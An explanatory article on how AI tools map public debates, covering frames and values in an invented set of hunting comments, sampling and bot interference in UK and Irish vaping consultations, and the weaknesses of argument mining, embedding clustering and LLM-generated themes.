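# AI-assisted maps of public debates: frames, values and arguments

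## What a map of a public debate shows

A debate map is a structured overview of a public debate, made from people's texts or votes. It can be a diagram, a table of themes or a written summary. Governments, citizens' assemblies and researchers make debate maps because a contested issue often draws more text than the people judging it will read. People did this work by hand for a long time, but much of the sorting and drafting is now done by language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can classify, extract and write it.

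The readers of a map are often deliberators, people who discuss an issue and judge it together. Many are members of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected and broadly representative group that hears evidence and makes recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. *Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defines deliberation as communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. This definition is minimal on purpose, so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction in terms. The political theorist Simone Chambers, in a definition reproduced by Politika, adds that participants must be willing to revise their preferences in light of what others tell them. Taken together, these definitions describe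 deliberation as discussion in which people weigh reasons and are willing to revise their views before a decision.

Most of the raw material for a map of a public debate comes from people who were not deliberating. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland note in *Position* (2026) that when agencies invite comments on a proposed regulation, people mostly broadcast their views without engaging with anyone else's. A map typically presents these views to people who are about to deliberate.

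### Before, during and after a discussion

Before deliberators meet, they can use a map to learn what the wider public has said. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly needed such a briefing in late 2016, when it invited submissions on the Eighth Amendment, the clause of the constitution that restricted abortion, and received more than 13,500. The secretariat compiled 300 of them for members to read or skim before their meeting, in the Citizens' Assembly's *Random Sample of Submissions Received on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*. A point that only 13 people had made had roughly a one-in-four chance of appearing in that sample. A later topic, referendums, drew far fewer submissions, so the secretariat could produce a simple debate map, the Citizens' Assembly's *Signpost Document Referenda*, which summarised the key points of all 206 submissions that the secretariat had published.

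A map can show participants the state of a discussion while it is still under way. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes online platforms for very large groups as a loop. Participants propose ideas, other participants approve or disapprove of them, software turns the results into one overview, and participants respond to the overview with new ideas. Grossi calls the overview step sense-making. Participants need it because each has seen only the ideas that happened to appear on their own screen. But an idea that drops out of the overview in one round will probably attract fewer responses in the next.

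Chwalisz and colleagues worry that organisers of face-to-face assemblies will be tempted to give the transcripts to a language model and hand the resulting list of themes back to the group as "what you said". Practitioners compare the effect to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues prefer a first draft that a facilitator checks and the group then revises, or a diagram that the group explores for itself.

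Once a discussion or consultation has ended, a map can report the results to those who decide. Officials may have a lot to read by then. The European Commission, according to *23 recommendations on the EU budget*, attached the contributions of a citizens' panel and an accompanying online platform to its proposal for the EU's next long-term budget. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* suggests that platforms have put many of their AI features at this late stage because it seems less risky than using AI during the discussion. It is riskier in one respect, because an official may have no chance to discover what a poor report missed, whereas deliberators with a poor briefing can still find the gaps by talking to one another. Many of the features that People Powered observed are also visible only to organisers, so contributors cannot object either.

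### Six comments, sorted by hand

The following six comments are invented answers to the question "Should animal hunting be banned?" For *PAKT*, Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2024) collected 409 real arguments on this question from the website debate.org to try out their system for labelling arguments.

- (A) "Shooting animals for fun is cruel."
- (B) "Culling deer protects young woodland."
- (C) "Hunting is wiping out rare species."
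- (D) "My family eats what we shoot."
- (E) "Ban trophy hunting but allow hunting for food."
- (F) "My people have hunted here for generations and nobody asked us."

Each of these is a contribution, meaning one person's comment, speech turn or consultation response. An argument consists of a conclusion and at least one premise, which is a reason offered in support of the conclusion. Hardly any of the six contributions are complete arguments. Comment C gives a premise but leaves the reader to supply the conclusion, presumably that hunting should be banned, and comment E gives only a conclusion. People normally write this way, so whoever makes the map, whether a person or a program, has to guess the missing parts.

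Comments that do not look like arguments should stay on the map. Comments D and F are closer to testimony, in which people state their own experience in their own words. Bächtiger and colleagues report that theorists of deliberation have largely stopped insisting on "reasons" and now speak of relevant considerations, a wider category that includes testimony and storytelling. The theorists made this change partly because members of marginalised groups may find these forms of speech easier to use than formal argument.

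A contribution's stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated proposal, here a ban. Its frame is the aspect of the issue it presents as the one that matters. A value is a general goal or principle it appeals to. *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026) adopts the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition, which adds that values guide people across situations, so somebody who cares about tradition will care about it in debates on both marriage and school uniforms. A concept is a specific idea that arguments on the issue mention or imply, such as trophy hunting.

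People easily confuse frames with values, but comment D shows the difference. Its frame is food, because it presents hunting as a way to get meat. Its value is something like providing for one's family. Another hunter could use the same frame with a different value by writing that a wild deer has a better life than a factory-farmed pig. That comment would still be about food, but it would appeal to concern for animals, the value behind comment A. A map of frames alone would group the two hunters together, while a map of values alone would group the second hunter with the person who finds hunting cruel.

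| Comment | Stance on a ban | Frame | Value | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | For, at least for sport | Animal suffering | Concern for animals | Sport hunting |
| B | Against | State of nature | Care for nature | Deer culling |
| C | For | State of nature | Care for nature | Rare species |
| D | Against | Food | Providing for family | Hunting for food |
| E | For in part | Purpose of the hunt | None stated | Trophy hunting |
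| F | Probably against | Custom, and who decides | Tradition, having a say | Ancestral hunting |

The frames in this table are issue-specific. Someone chose them to suit the hunting debate, and most would be useless in a debate about interest rates. Generic frames fit any issue, so a researcher can use them to compare the hunting debate with one on abortion. Plenz and colleagues used a generic set of 15 that includes morality, cultural identity, and health and safety. Comment A fits well enough under morality, but generic frames can miss detail. "Cultural identity" would cover the first half of comment F but not the second, where the writer complains that nobody asked.

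The table also shows that the definition of a camp, a group of people treated as sharing a position, determines who is in it. Sorting by stance puts B, D and F in one camp, though they have no reason in common. Sorting by value puts B and C together, although they want opposite things.

### What the software adds

Six comments can be sorted by hand in a few minutes. For 13,500, most projects use software, and much of it starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. An algorithm can then group similar texts into clusters without anyone having named the themes beforehand. But comments B and C, which are both about what hunting does to nature, might well get similar lists despite taking opposite sides.

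Language models work directly on the wording. Given an instruction, a model can label the stance of each comment, write out the conclusion that comment C leaves unsaid, or draft a paragraph on the whole debate. It can also write a fluent sentence that no contribution supports. Traceability is therefore important, meaning that readers can go from any statement in a map to the contributions it is based on.

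To find out how well software assigns labels, researchers usually compare its labels with those of human readers. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of right labels that the software found. The F1 score combines them into one number from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Singh's bachelor's thesis, two human readers separately marked values, conflicts between values and points of agreement in five British parliamentary debates. Both marked the same 18 items, but the first reader marked another 14 and the second another 20. If the second reader's marks count as the right answers, the first reader's precision is 18 out of 32, recall is 18 out of 38, and F1 is 0.51. A program's middling score on such an open-ended task may therefore reflect the vagueness of the task as much as any weakness in the program.

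Some programs give each text a score instead of a label. Researchers often report the AUC for these programs, which is the chance that the program ranks a true case above a false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a program scores the six comments on how likely each is to mention food. Only D and E mention it, so there are eight pairs of a true case and a false one. If D outscores all four false cases and E outscores all of them except B, the program ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, and its AUC is 0.875.

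### Four questions to put to a map

Readers can look to a map of any form for what people said, how many said it, why, and where people agree. The small table shows some of these better than others.

The map is best at showing what was said, because the reader can check each row against the comment. It also shows two comments for a ban, three against and one in between, but this only counts contributions. Even the 409 real arguments, about 46% of which favoured a ban, measure only the opinions of people who chose to write on a debating website. Counts are also a poor guide to importance. Only one contributor holds the view in comment F, and its content is unlike that of the other five comments, but it may be the one deliberators most need to see if hunting rights in the area turn out to depend on consent.

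Asking why people hold a stance reveals their frames, values and beliefs about the facts. Comments B and C appeal to the same value but disagree about the effects of hunting. A deliberator who knew only that one opposed a ban and the other supported it would probably guess that they disagreed about how much nature matters.

Agreement is the hardest thing to infer from a set of comments. The comments don't show whether A, who objects to shooting for fun, and D, who shoots for food, would both accept E's proposal. It seems to suit them both, but D never mentioned trophy hunting, and A might object to killing animals for any purpose. Somebody would have to ask them, roughly as the platform Polis does by having participants vote on one another's statements.

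### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

It is also worth looking for agreement among people who disagree on the answer. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) proposes that people who will never agree on a decision can still reach meta-consensus, which takes three forms. People can recognise one another's values as legitimate without agreeing on which should take priority. They can accept that a disputed belief is credible and relevant without holding it themselves. And they can agree on which options are open, or on the nature of the choice between them, while preferring different ones. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes the result as agreement about the nature of the issue.

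Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. Two groups put the environment first but disagreed about the road. The Preservationists believed it harmed the environment and wanted it closed. The Optimists wanted to keep the road because they believed it would help the environment, perhaps by bringing visitors who would come to care about the forest. In 2000 a jury of 12 citizens spent four days considering five options, from sealing the road to closing it. At first, no option was the top choice of more than four jurors. By the end seven favoured closure. The jurors had not reached consensus, but they now agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and keeping it open in any form, because any open road would invite further development.

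The hunting comments suggest how a good map could help deliberation. Reading comments B and C side by side shows that they concern different animals, so both could be true even though they seem to contradict each other about whether hunting is good for nature. Deliberators could then move on to asking which species and where. Comment E turns a yes-or-no question into several options. Comments A and F express two values, concern for animals and respect for tradition, that each side might otherwise overlook in the other.

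A map cannot make people recognise each other's views, though. Dryzek and Niemeyer retell the story of a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, with 60 to 70 participants who included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians. The activists saw AIDS as a public health issue, and the fundamentalists saw it as a moral one. Each side rejected the other's frame, and they would have learned nothing new from a chart of the two frames on the first day. After months of confronting one another, they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral perspectives.

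The later study *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how often discussion brings people closer to this kind of shared understanding. Before and after deliberating, participants in 19 forums placed statements about the issue on a scale from agreement to disagreement and ranked the policy options. The study's Deliberative Reason Index compares, for every pair of participants, how alike their views on the statements are with how alike their rankings are. A pair whose views and rankings both correlate at 0.2 is perfectly consistent, although the two agree on very little. If their views correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at −0.3, they share reasons but tend to prefer opposite options, so some consideration has probably not come out yet. The index rose in the vast majority of forums, and early work on building the group and its norms helped most,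 which is a reason to expect less from any document, even a good one.

Letting software do the deliberating does not look promising either. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five language models on topics from citizens' assemblies. The models' discussions matched human deliberation on measures such as respect and justification, but their gains on the index were small. The models also began with about a third of the diversity of views of human assemblies.

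Dryzek and Niemeyer also warn that every meta-consensus leaves something out and that powerful people can shape one. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, participants' preferences lined up along a scale from elitist to non-elitist. Afterwards, the scale ran from republican to monarchist. Dryzek and Niemeyer think it plausible that politicians had manufactured the earlier scale by campaigning against a "politician's republic". If so, an accurate map of the public debate before the poll would have presented the politicians' scale to participants as the structure of the issue.

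They also warn that participants should discover for themselves the dimension along which their preferences fall, rather than have an observer fix it. Anyone who makes a map is such an observer. The table above began with a column for stance on a ban, and the comments that fit it worst are E, whose writer wanted a different question, and F, whose writer wanted someone to ask.

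## Choosing whose words the map covers

The writer of comment F complained that nobody had asked. Where the mapmaker gets the texts largely determines whether people like that writer appear on a map, and two ways of asking about the same issue can bring in very different people.

Britain's debate about vaping is a good example, because the authorities invited views three times in about a year. The government's 2023 call for evidence on youth vaping drew 441 submissions, 27% of them from organisations (*Call for evidence outcome*, 2023). That October the Department of Health and Social Care opened a larger consultation and accepted 27,921 responses as genuine, only 3% of them from organisations (*Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, 2024). In April 2024 a House of Commons committee asked for written evidence on the bill that followed and received 56 submissions.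 *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how industry framed the issue, found from public information that 31 of these came from organisations with known links to the tobacco or nicotine industries. A map based only on the committee's evidence would therefore draw more than half of its submissions from organisations with industry links.

The usual inputs differ in similar ways:

| Input | Who contributes | Who is mostly missing | What a count measures |
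|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation responses | People and organisations who heard about it and care enough to fill in a form | People with mild views or little time | Submitted forms |
| Forum posts | Regular users | People who read but never post | Posts |
| Social media posts | Account holders, some of them organised or automated | People who avoid the platform or its arguments | Posts by accounts |
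| Assembly transcripts | Randomly selected people who accepted the invitation | People who declined, and quiet members | Turns at speaking |

Counts of forum posts can be especially misleading. *AI and Deliberation*, a review of 171 articles on AI in online discussions, cites research showing that a few highly active users often dominate such discussions. On social media, comments that seem to come from many independent people may be coordinated. *AI Within Online Discussions* (Carstens and Friess, 2024) cites studies of organised networks that orchestrate hostile comments and spread misinformation, sometimes using automated accounts.

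### Contributions and public opinion

Suppose that 20% of the public opposes a hunting ban. One opponent in 20 writes in, perhaps because hunters stand to lose something, but only one supporter in 400 does. Opponents will then write 83% of the comments. In general, if a share p of the public opposes the ban, opponents write in at rate r and supporters at rate s, then

opponents' share of comments = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s)

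The mapmaker sees only the 83%, which could also come from a public that is 83% opposed and whose two sides write in at the same rate. Collecting ten times as many comments would not help, because the mapmaker still would not know the rate at which each side writes in.

Weighting can correct part of the distortion if the mapmaker knows which groups the contributors belong to. Each person gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents. In the department's consultation, people aged 13 to 17 were 0.9% of the individuals who responded but about 6.8% of the population aged 13 and over, so each would get a weight of about 7.4. People aged 45 to 54 would get 0.64. Weighting by age seems fairer because the vaping measures were meant to protect children, but it works only if the respondents in each age group hold roughly the same views as everyone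 else in it. Only 248 people under 18 responded, and teenagers who fill in a government form are probably not typical of their age group.

Recruiting people whose views are missing doesn't always fill the gap. *Young people's perspectives on vape access and policy* reports on workshops with young people in Sheffield, who may have been more engaged with policy than their peers. None of them reported vaping, so they could describe what they saw around them but not what it was like to vape.

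A random sample is a better remedy, but it has to be a sample of people rather than submissions. Ireland's secretariat drew 300 submissions at random from more than 13,500. It could have used them to estimate the share of submissions making a given point to within about six percentage points, but not the share of the Irish public who agreed, which would take a poll of randomly chosen people. The UK department cited a poll of this kind, by YouGov and the charity Action on Smoking and Health, in which 75% of British adults supported banning sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging. Its own consultation could not have produced a comparable figure, because the main question on packaging offered three levels of restriction and no option to leave packaging alone.

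Self-selected contributions can still be useful. The Consultation Guru blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) warns that better analysis of contributions cannot make the contributors more representative of the people a decision affects. It also observes that people who run consultations have often seen one stakeholder's insight swing an argument. A mapmaker who aims to list the arguments wants to hear from the people who know or care most, and they are the most likely to write in. Random selection can easily miss them. If comment F's community makes up 0.5% of the population, an assembly of 100 people chosen purely at random has about a 61% chance of including none of its members.

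### Copies and campaigns

After collecting the texts, mapmakers have to decide which ones to keep. Identical comments may come from one person who submitted the same comment twice or from thousands who agreed with the same letter. In an earlier UK consultation, on plain packaging for tobacco, campaigns accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses. If a mapmaker kept them all, the other 2,444 would make up 0.4% of the map. Counting each standard letter only once would make the other responses easier to see but hide how many people had sent the letter. It is usually better to include a campaign's argument once and print the number of senders beside it.

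Near-copies are harder to handle because people often add a sentence of their own to a standard letter, and that sentence may be the only testimony in it. Software that deletes near-duplicates will delete this testimony too. The map will then leave it out, and the deletion may be a problem for a public body legally required to consider what people send.

### The vaping consultation of October 2023

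The department's consultation ran for eight weeks and received 118,756 responses in all. The department removed 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots, meaning automated programs. Among the remaining respondents who answered the question, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, 18% opposed them and 2.4% did not know. If all the removed responses opposed restrictions, and everyone else answered the question, then support before cleaning would have been

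0.796 × 27,921 / 118,756 ≈ 0.19

So one cleaning decision moved apparent support from about 19% to about 80%.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath investigated the episode using a freedom-of-information request and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the removed responses answered only three questions, and that over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Maani and Gilmore put apparent opposition before cleaning at 81.3%. This is the entire remainder from the sum above, so they seem to have counted the few "don't knows" as opponents. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their work the first peer-reviewed evidence that bots have interfered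 on a large scale with an official consultation on public health.

The department says that it looked for data that did not fit how a person moves through the form. It often found duplicates arriving rapidly from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The department calls its identification unambiguous, and it may well be right, but it has not disclosed its exact methods. It gave Maani and Gilmore the content of the responses but not the metadata, so they could not check the classification or tell who was responsible. Independent checking matters because a campaign website that forwarded clicks from genuine supporters might leave some of the same traces.

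None of the removed responses contained free text, so including them would not have changed a map of the arguments people wrote in this consultation. It also would not have changed the results on questions the bots skipped, such as the one on flavours. On that question, 51% of accepted respondents opposed restrictions, but the government still decided to seek powers to restrict flavours.

Some of the free-text comments may still have come from bots. The department caught responses that did not fit the form's normal path, but a bot that filled in the whole form, comments included, would have been harder to catch. Any that got through are among the 27,921. Similarly, the screening for the survey described in *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria* could catch a bot that submitted an empty questionnaire but not one that completed it.

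Bots have also written free text elsewhere. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men. The survey received 13 responses in six months, then more than 2,000 in a single day after the link appeared on social media. Twenty-four supposed participants gave the same answer, word for word, when asked how using apps made them feel about themselves. The repetition revealed that they were bots, but a current language model could easily write 24 different answers.

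Fake copies of a real argument mostly distort how large that argument appears on a map of arguments. Fake testimony does more damage. "Culling deer protects young woodland" is true or false no matter who wrote it, but deliberators have little reason to care about comment F if a program invented the family history in it.

Screening for fake respondents can fail, and it can exclude real people. *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey* describes a survey that used a ReCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, and a screening question. Fake respondents soon learned to pass both. Blocking repeated IP addresses, another common measure, can also block real people who share a connection in a library or a hostel.

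### Who is speaking, and in what words

A mapmaker often knows very little about the contributors. Ireland's vaping consultation, held from November 2023 to January 2024, received 15,821 responses. The health department collected no identifying information, so it could not pick out fraudulent responses, and it accepted people's word that they lived in Ireland. The headline of an Irish Times report, *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), points to another difficulty, paid responses. Checks for bots and duplicates would miss these, and only information about the contributors would reveal them.

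Asking contributors about themselves helps, within limits. The UK department required all respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. It summarised their views but disregarded them when deciding policy. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry, so it could not have distinguished a vape retailer who didn't mention their business from any other member of the public. People also misread such questions. In a Scottish Government consultation, analysts changed three respondents' declared industry links to "no links", typically because the respondents had explained that they vaped. Without those explanations, the analysts could not have corrected the answers. Missing author profiles also limit research datasets, including the hunting arguments in *PAKT*.

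Transcribing speech introduces errors before mapping begins. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with unfamiliar accents and overlapping speech, so some speakers lose more of their words than others. Consultation Guru describes one safeguard in Dembrane, a Dutch product that transcribes small-group conversations recorded on participants' phones. Dembrane produces an analysis while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge it. They also need to see the transcript, because the themes in the analysis won't necessarily reveal that a sentence is missing.

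Translation can change an argument without an obvious mistake. "My people" in comment F could mean a family or an indigenous nation, and many languages would force the translator to choose. If the translator picks "my family", a claim about collective rights becomes a story about a hobby. Keeping the original beside the translation at least lets someone notice the change.

### What counts as an argument

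Even after cleaning, the software can exclude a contribution if it does not recognise it as an argument. Carstens and Friess trace this problem to the way researchers turned theory into tools. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described rational discussion as a cooperative search for truth, in which people defend disputed claims with reasons or revise them in response to criticism. Tool builders mostly reduced this to detecting reasons through argument mining, which automatically identifies claims, premises and the links between them. Some of these systems classify stories, questions and simple expressions of agreement as non-argumentative and discard them. Of the 171 articles in *AI and Deliberation*, 115 dealt with rationality, while equality received much less attention.

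Such a system would probably leave out Comment F, which is two statements of fact joined by "and", with no conclusion and no "because". A lawyer for the same community might have written, "The ban should not go ahead, because it overrides customary hunting rights and the government has not consulted the people who hold them." The software would probably keep this version because it has a conclusion and two premises. The two versions make nearly the same point, but the lawyer's gets onto the map because it is written in a style that people mostly learn through education. Carstens and Friess argue that argument mining therefore risks excluding minority voices and favouring the educated. They think removing bias from the training data is not enough, because the harm comes from using the tool in an unequal society.

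Their argument is ethical, and it doesn't establish how often tools discard testimony or whose testimony they discard. The review also relies on a literature search from mid-2022, and today's language models can easily infer the conclusion that comment F leaves unstated. But whether a model includes the comment depends largely on its instructions. It probably would if told to record every relevant consideration, but might still leave the comment out if told to list "the arguments and the reasons given for them."

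Human analysts also select which views to include. In the vaping consultation, software grouped individuals' comments by their wording, and at least two officials chose a theme for each group after looking at its typical words and a sample of quotes. Officials sorted only the organisations' comments by hand. Unusual views can still reach the final report. The department's report mentions respondents who wanted an exemption for shisha because of its cultural importance to some groups, an argument similar to comment F's. But readers of the report cannot tell which views were missed in the sorting or dropped in the summarising.

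To compare software with analysts, a researcher would need contributions from people who had stated their education and background. Independent readers, including some from the communities concerned, would mark every relevant consideration. The researcher would check how many of these the software and the analysts each kept, counting testimony and explicit argument separately. Pairs such as comment F and the lawyer's version would show whether wording alone affected what was kept.

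An overall score could easily mislead. Suppose the software keeps 90% of explicit arguments and 50% of testimony, while the analysts keep 80% and 70%. If four in five contributions are explicit arguments, the software keeps 82% of all contributions and the analysts keep 78%, so the software scores higher even though it loses half the testimony. The analysts would also have to work to a real consultation's deadline, because the software would be replacing officials who have limited time to read thousands of comments.

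## Extracting and grouping arguments

After deciding which contributions to keep, a mapmaker may still have thousands, most of which repeat points that other people have made. Software can extract the arguments from each text, a task called argument mining, and group texts that make the same point. Many projects skip extraction and group whole comments, which works well only when each comment makes one point.

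### Taking arguments apart

The lawyer's version of comment F shows how argument mining works. The software splits the sentence into three units, then labels "The ban should not go ahead" as a conclusion and the two reasons, about customary rights and consultation, as premises. Next, it identifies related units and labels each relation as support or attack. Both premises support the conclusion, so the result is a diagram with two arrows pointing to one box. Stance classification is a separate task, in which the software classifies the whole text by its position on a proposal such as the ban.

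An attack can target a claim or the step from a claim to a conclusion. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) call the first a rebuttal and the second an undercut in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*. If the writer of comment C had added "so we should ban it", the reply "Rare species are recovering" would be a rebuttal. "Poachers do the killing, and they would ignore a ban" would be an undercut, because it accepts that species are dying out but denies that a ban would help. The difference matters to deliberators, who could settle the rebuttal by counting animals but would need evidence about poachers to settle the undercut.

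Speeches need an extra step because nobody has marked where each argument begins. Irani, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, slide a three-sentence window along each speech and have a model judge whether each window contains an argument. If two overlapping windows both qualify, they keep only the one with the higher confidence, so they may count only one argument when a speaker makes two in four sentences. The model was right 89% of the time on formally structured arguments but only 76% on informal ones. This gap supports the worry that extraction favours people who argue formally.

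Language models do poorly on some standard tests of argument mining. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks. The best model on the mining tasks, GPT-4.1, averaged an F1 of 0.60 on them when given a few examples. It scored only 0.21 at splitting web discussions into units, and even a model trained specifically for that task scored only 0.27.

These scores understate how well the models perform, because a unit counts as correct only if its boundaries exactly match those a person chose. Under this rule, Pirozelli and colleagues' system, which uses GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models, scored 0.33 at finding units in student essays, while an older specialised system scored 0.85. Pirozelli and colleagues' system was also tested on 42 short arguments from a textbook, with a person checking the results and ignoring small differences in wording. In that test, it found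 the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and got about 81% of the links right. Many of its apparent errors came from merging two sentences that the textbook's author had kept apart.

The system could not handle arguments with unstated conclusions, such as comment C, and its output varied considerably between runs. Both weaknesses could harm a debate map more than a misplaced boundary, which does little harm.

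Stance is easier to label, though accuracy depends heavily on the options. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 labelled 91.9% of arguments from debating websites correctly when it only had to choose between for and against. It got 78.0% right on a set of sentences that included some with no argument. Asking the same question in several wordings and taking a vote typically improved results by two to eight percentage points. The models had trouble with implicit criticism, which is all that comment F contains. Newer models have since overtaken these, so a project starting today should get somewhat better results, but comment E would still not fit a choice between for and against.

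Models with extra training on argument data now lead the standard tests, according to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), but it is hard to trace why such a model linked two particular claims. A large consultation also has far too many possible links to check. If each of Ireland's 13,500 submissions on abortion had made a single argument, there would be about 91 million pairs in which one argument might support or attack the other. Most mapmakers therefore group similar texts instead of mapping every link of support and attack.

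### Measuring similarity

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, allow a program to calculate how alike two texts are. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, each with n numbers,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

If each list is drawn as an arrow, the result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a tidy meaning. For illustration, suppose that a model gave each hunting comment just three:

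| Comment | Nature | Sport and cruelty | Home and custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shooting for fun is cruel) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B (culling deer protects woodland) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C (hunting wipes out rare species) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D (my family eats what we shoot) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E (ban trophy hunting only) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| F (nobody asked my people) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

For B and C, the calculation is

(4×4 + 1×1 + 0×1) / (√17 × √18) ≈ 0.97

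This makes B and C the most similar of the 15 pairs despite their opposite stances, because people who disagree about what hunting does to nature use many of the same words. Sorting the comments by stance before grouping them would separate B from C, but errors in the stance labels would carry over into the groups. Similarity is also an imperfect guide in general. Irani and colleagues tested the embedding model they use on pairs of arguments that people had rated for similarity, and it reached an F1 of 0.70.

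### How many clusters?

One common way to form clusters is to start with every comment on its own and repeatedly merge the two groups with the highest average similarity. With the numbers above, B and C merge at 0.97 and D and F at 0.94. E joins D and F at 0.77, and A joins B and C at 0.46. The mapmaker decides when to stop:

| Number of clusters | Members | Plausible names |
|---|---|---|
| Four | A / B, C / D, F / E | Cruelty / Protecting nature / Family and tradition / A partial ban |
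| Three | A / B, C / D, E, F | Cruelty / Protecting nature / Hunting as a way of life |
| Two | A, B, C / D, E, F | Animals and nature / Hunting as a way of life |

The same six comments produce a different map depending on the number of clusters. With four clusters, the map includes a possible compromise. With three, the compromise is merged into a cluster about hunters' lives. With two, the debate looks like a contest between nature lovers and hunters, and comment B, which defends culling, is grouped with the nature lovers.

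Some methods, such as the popular HDBSCAN, do not need the number of clusters in advance. HDBSCAN forms clusters where many texts lie close together and leaves out the rest as outliers. The mapmaker still has to set the minimum cluster size, which has much the same effect as choosing the number of clusters. Irani and colleagues treat outliers as noise that lowers a debate's "coherence". That is reasonable for comparing congressional hearings with Reddit threads, but a mapmaker should read the outliers by hand, because in a set of thousands a comment like F could easily be one of them.

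*Indicative Summarization of Long Discussions* (Syed, Schwabe and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that combined clustering with language models. It worked on long discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The system computed an embedding for each sentence, shortened the embeddings with UMAP, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. A language model then named each cluster, and another assigned generic frames such as morality or economics. The result resembled a table of contents, with frames as headings and cluster names beneath them.

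Before naming the clusters, the system dropped an average of 23% of sentences because they were about the conversation rather than the topic, such as "I agree with you". This also removed some evidence of how many people shared a view. The model that named each cluster was given only the sentences nearest its centre, so unusual sentences could not affect the name. Human judges compared names from five models and rated GPT-3.5's the best, but even a fluent name can mislead. For example, "Protecting nature" hides the disagreement between B and C, which "Does hunting help or harm nature?" would show.

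Five people tried the finished summaries. All five preferred them to the original web page and to a search engine for exploring a discussion, but three preferred the web page for finding where to add their own argument. A test this small shows little more than that the idea was worth pursuing.

### What a flat picture distorts

Mapmakers often draw clusters as clouds of dots on a page. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions and a page has two, so the drawing cannot keep all the distances right. For example, four comments that are all equally unlike one another could sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges in three dimensions, but no arrangement on a page keeps them all equally far apart. If the four dots form a square, the pairs on the diagonals are 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides, even though the comments in every pair are equally different.

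UMAP deals with this by trying to keep close neighbours together, and it is less accurate over longer distances. Readers can therefore usually trust that two dots in the same clump represent similar texts, but clumps at opposite edges of the page don't necessarily represent the most opposed views, and a wide gap isn't necessarily a sign of polarisation. B and C would be almost on top of each other. Syed and colleagues also ran UMAP before clustering. In such a system, the distortion can change which sentences are grouped together as well as how the picture looks.

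### Themes from a language model

Instead of clustering embeddings, a mapmaker can ask a language model to read the comments and propose a list of themes. A person edits the list, and the model then assigns each comment to one or more of the themes on it. The UK government's tool Consult works broadly like this. For the six hunting comments, the result might be:

| Theme | Comments | Share of comments |
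|---|---|---|
| Cruelty to animals | A | 17% |
| Effects on nature | B, C | 33% |
| Hunting for food | D, E | 33% |
| Different rules for different kinds of hunting | E | 17% |
| Customary hunting | F | 17% |
| Lack of consultation | F | 17% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because E and F each have two themes. Under the clustering method above, each comment could belong to only one group, so F's grouping reflected family and tradition but not the complaint that nobody asked. B and C still share the theme "Effects on nature", but the mapmaker can separate them by telling the model to write every theme as a position, which gives "Hunting protects nature" and "Hunting harms nature". The instructions therefore matter as much as the number of clusters does in the other method. A mapmaker who asked for no more than three themes would probably lose the consultation complaint again.

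*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the French energy company ENGIE uses to follow public debates about its projects. The system combines the two methods. A language model proposes topics from separate parts of the collection, such as the documents from each quarter. An algorithm then clusters the proposals, and the model merges them into a list of topics with descriptions. The developers report that ordinary clustering consistently missed what was specific to each debate, but they give no figures for the comparison.

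The system computes the cosine similarity between each paragraph and each topic description, then assigns the paragraph up to three topics that score above 0.15. In the toy example, 13 of the 15 pairs of comments would pass that threshold. Embedding models differ so much in their typical scores that a threshold of 0.15 may be sensible for one model but useless for another. A mapmaker has to find the right value by reading paragraphs that score above and below it.

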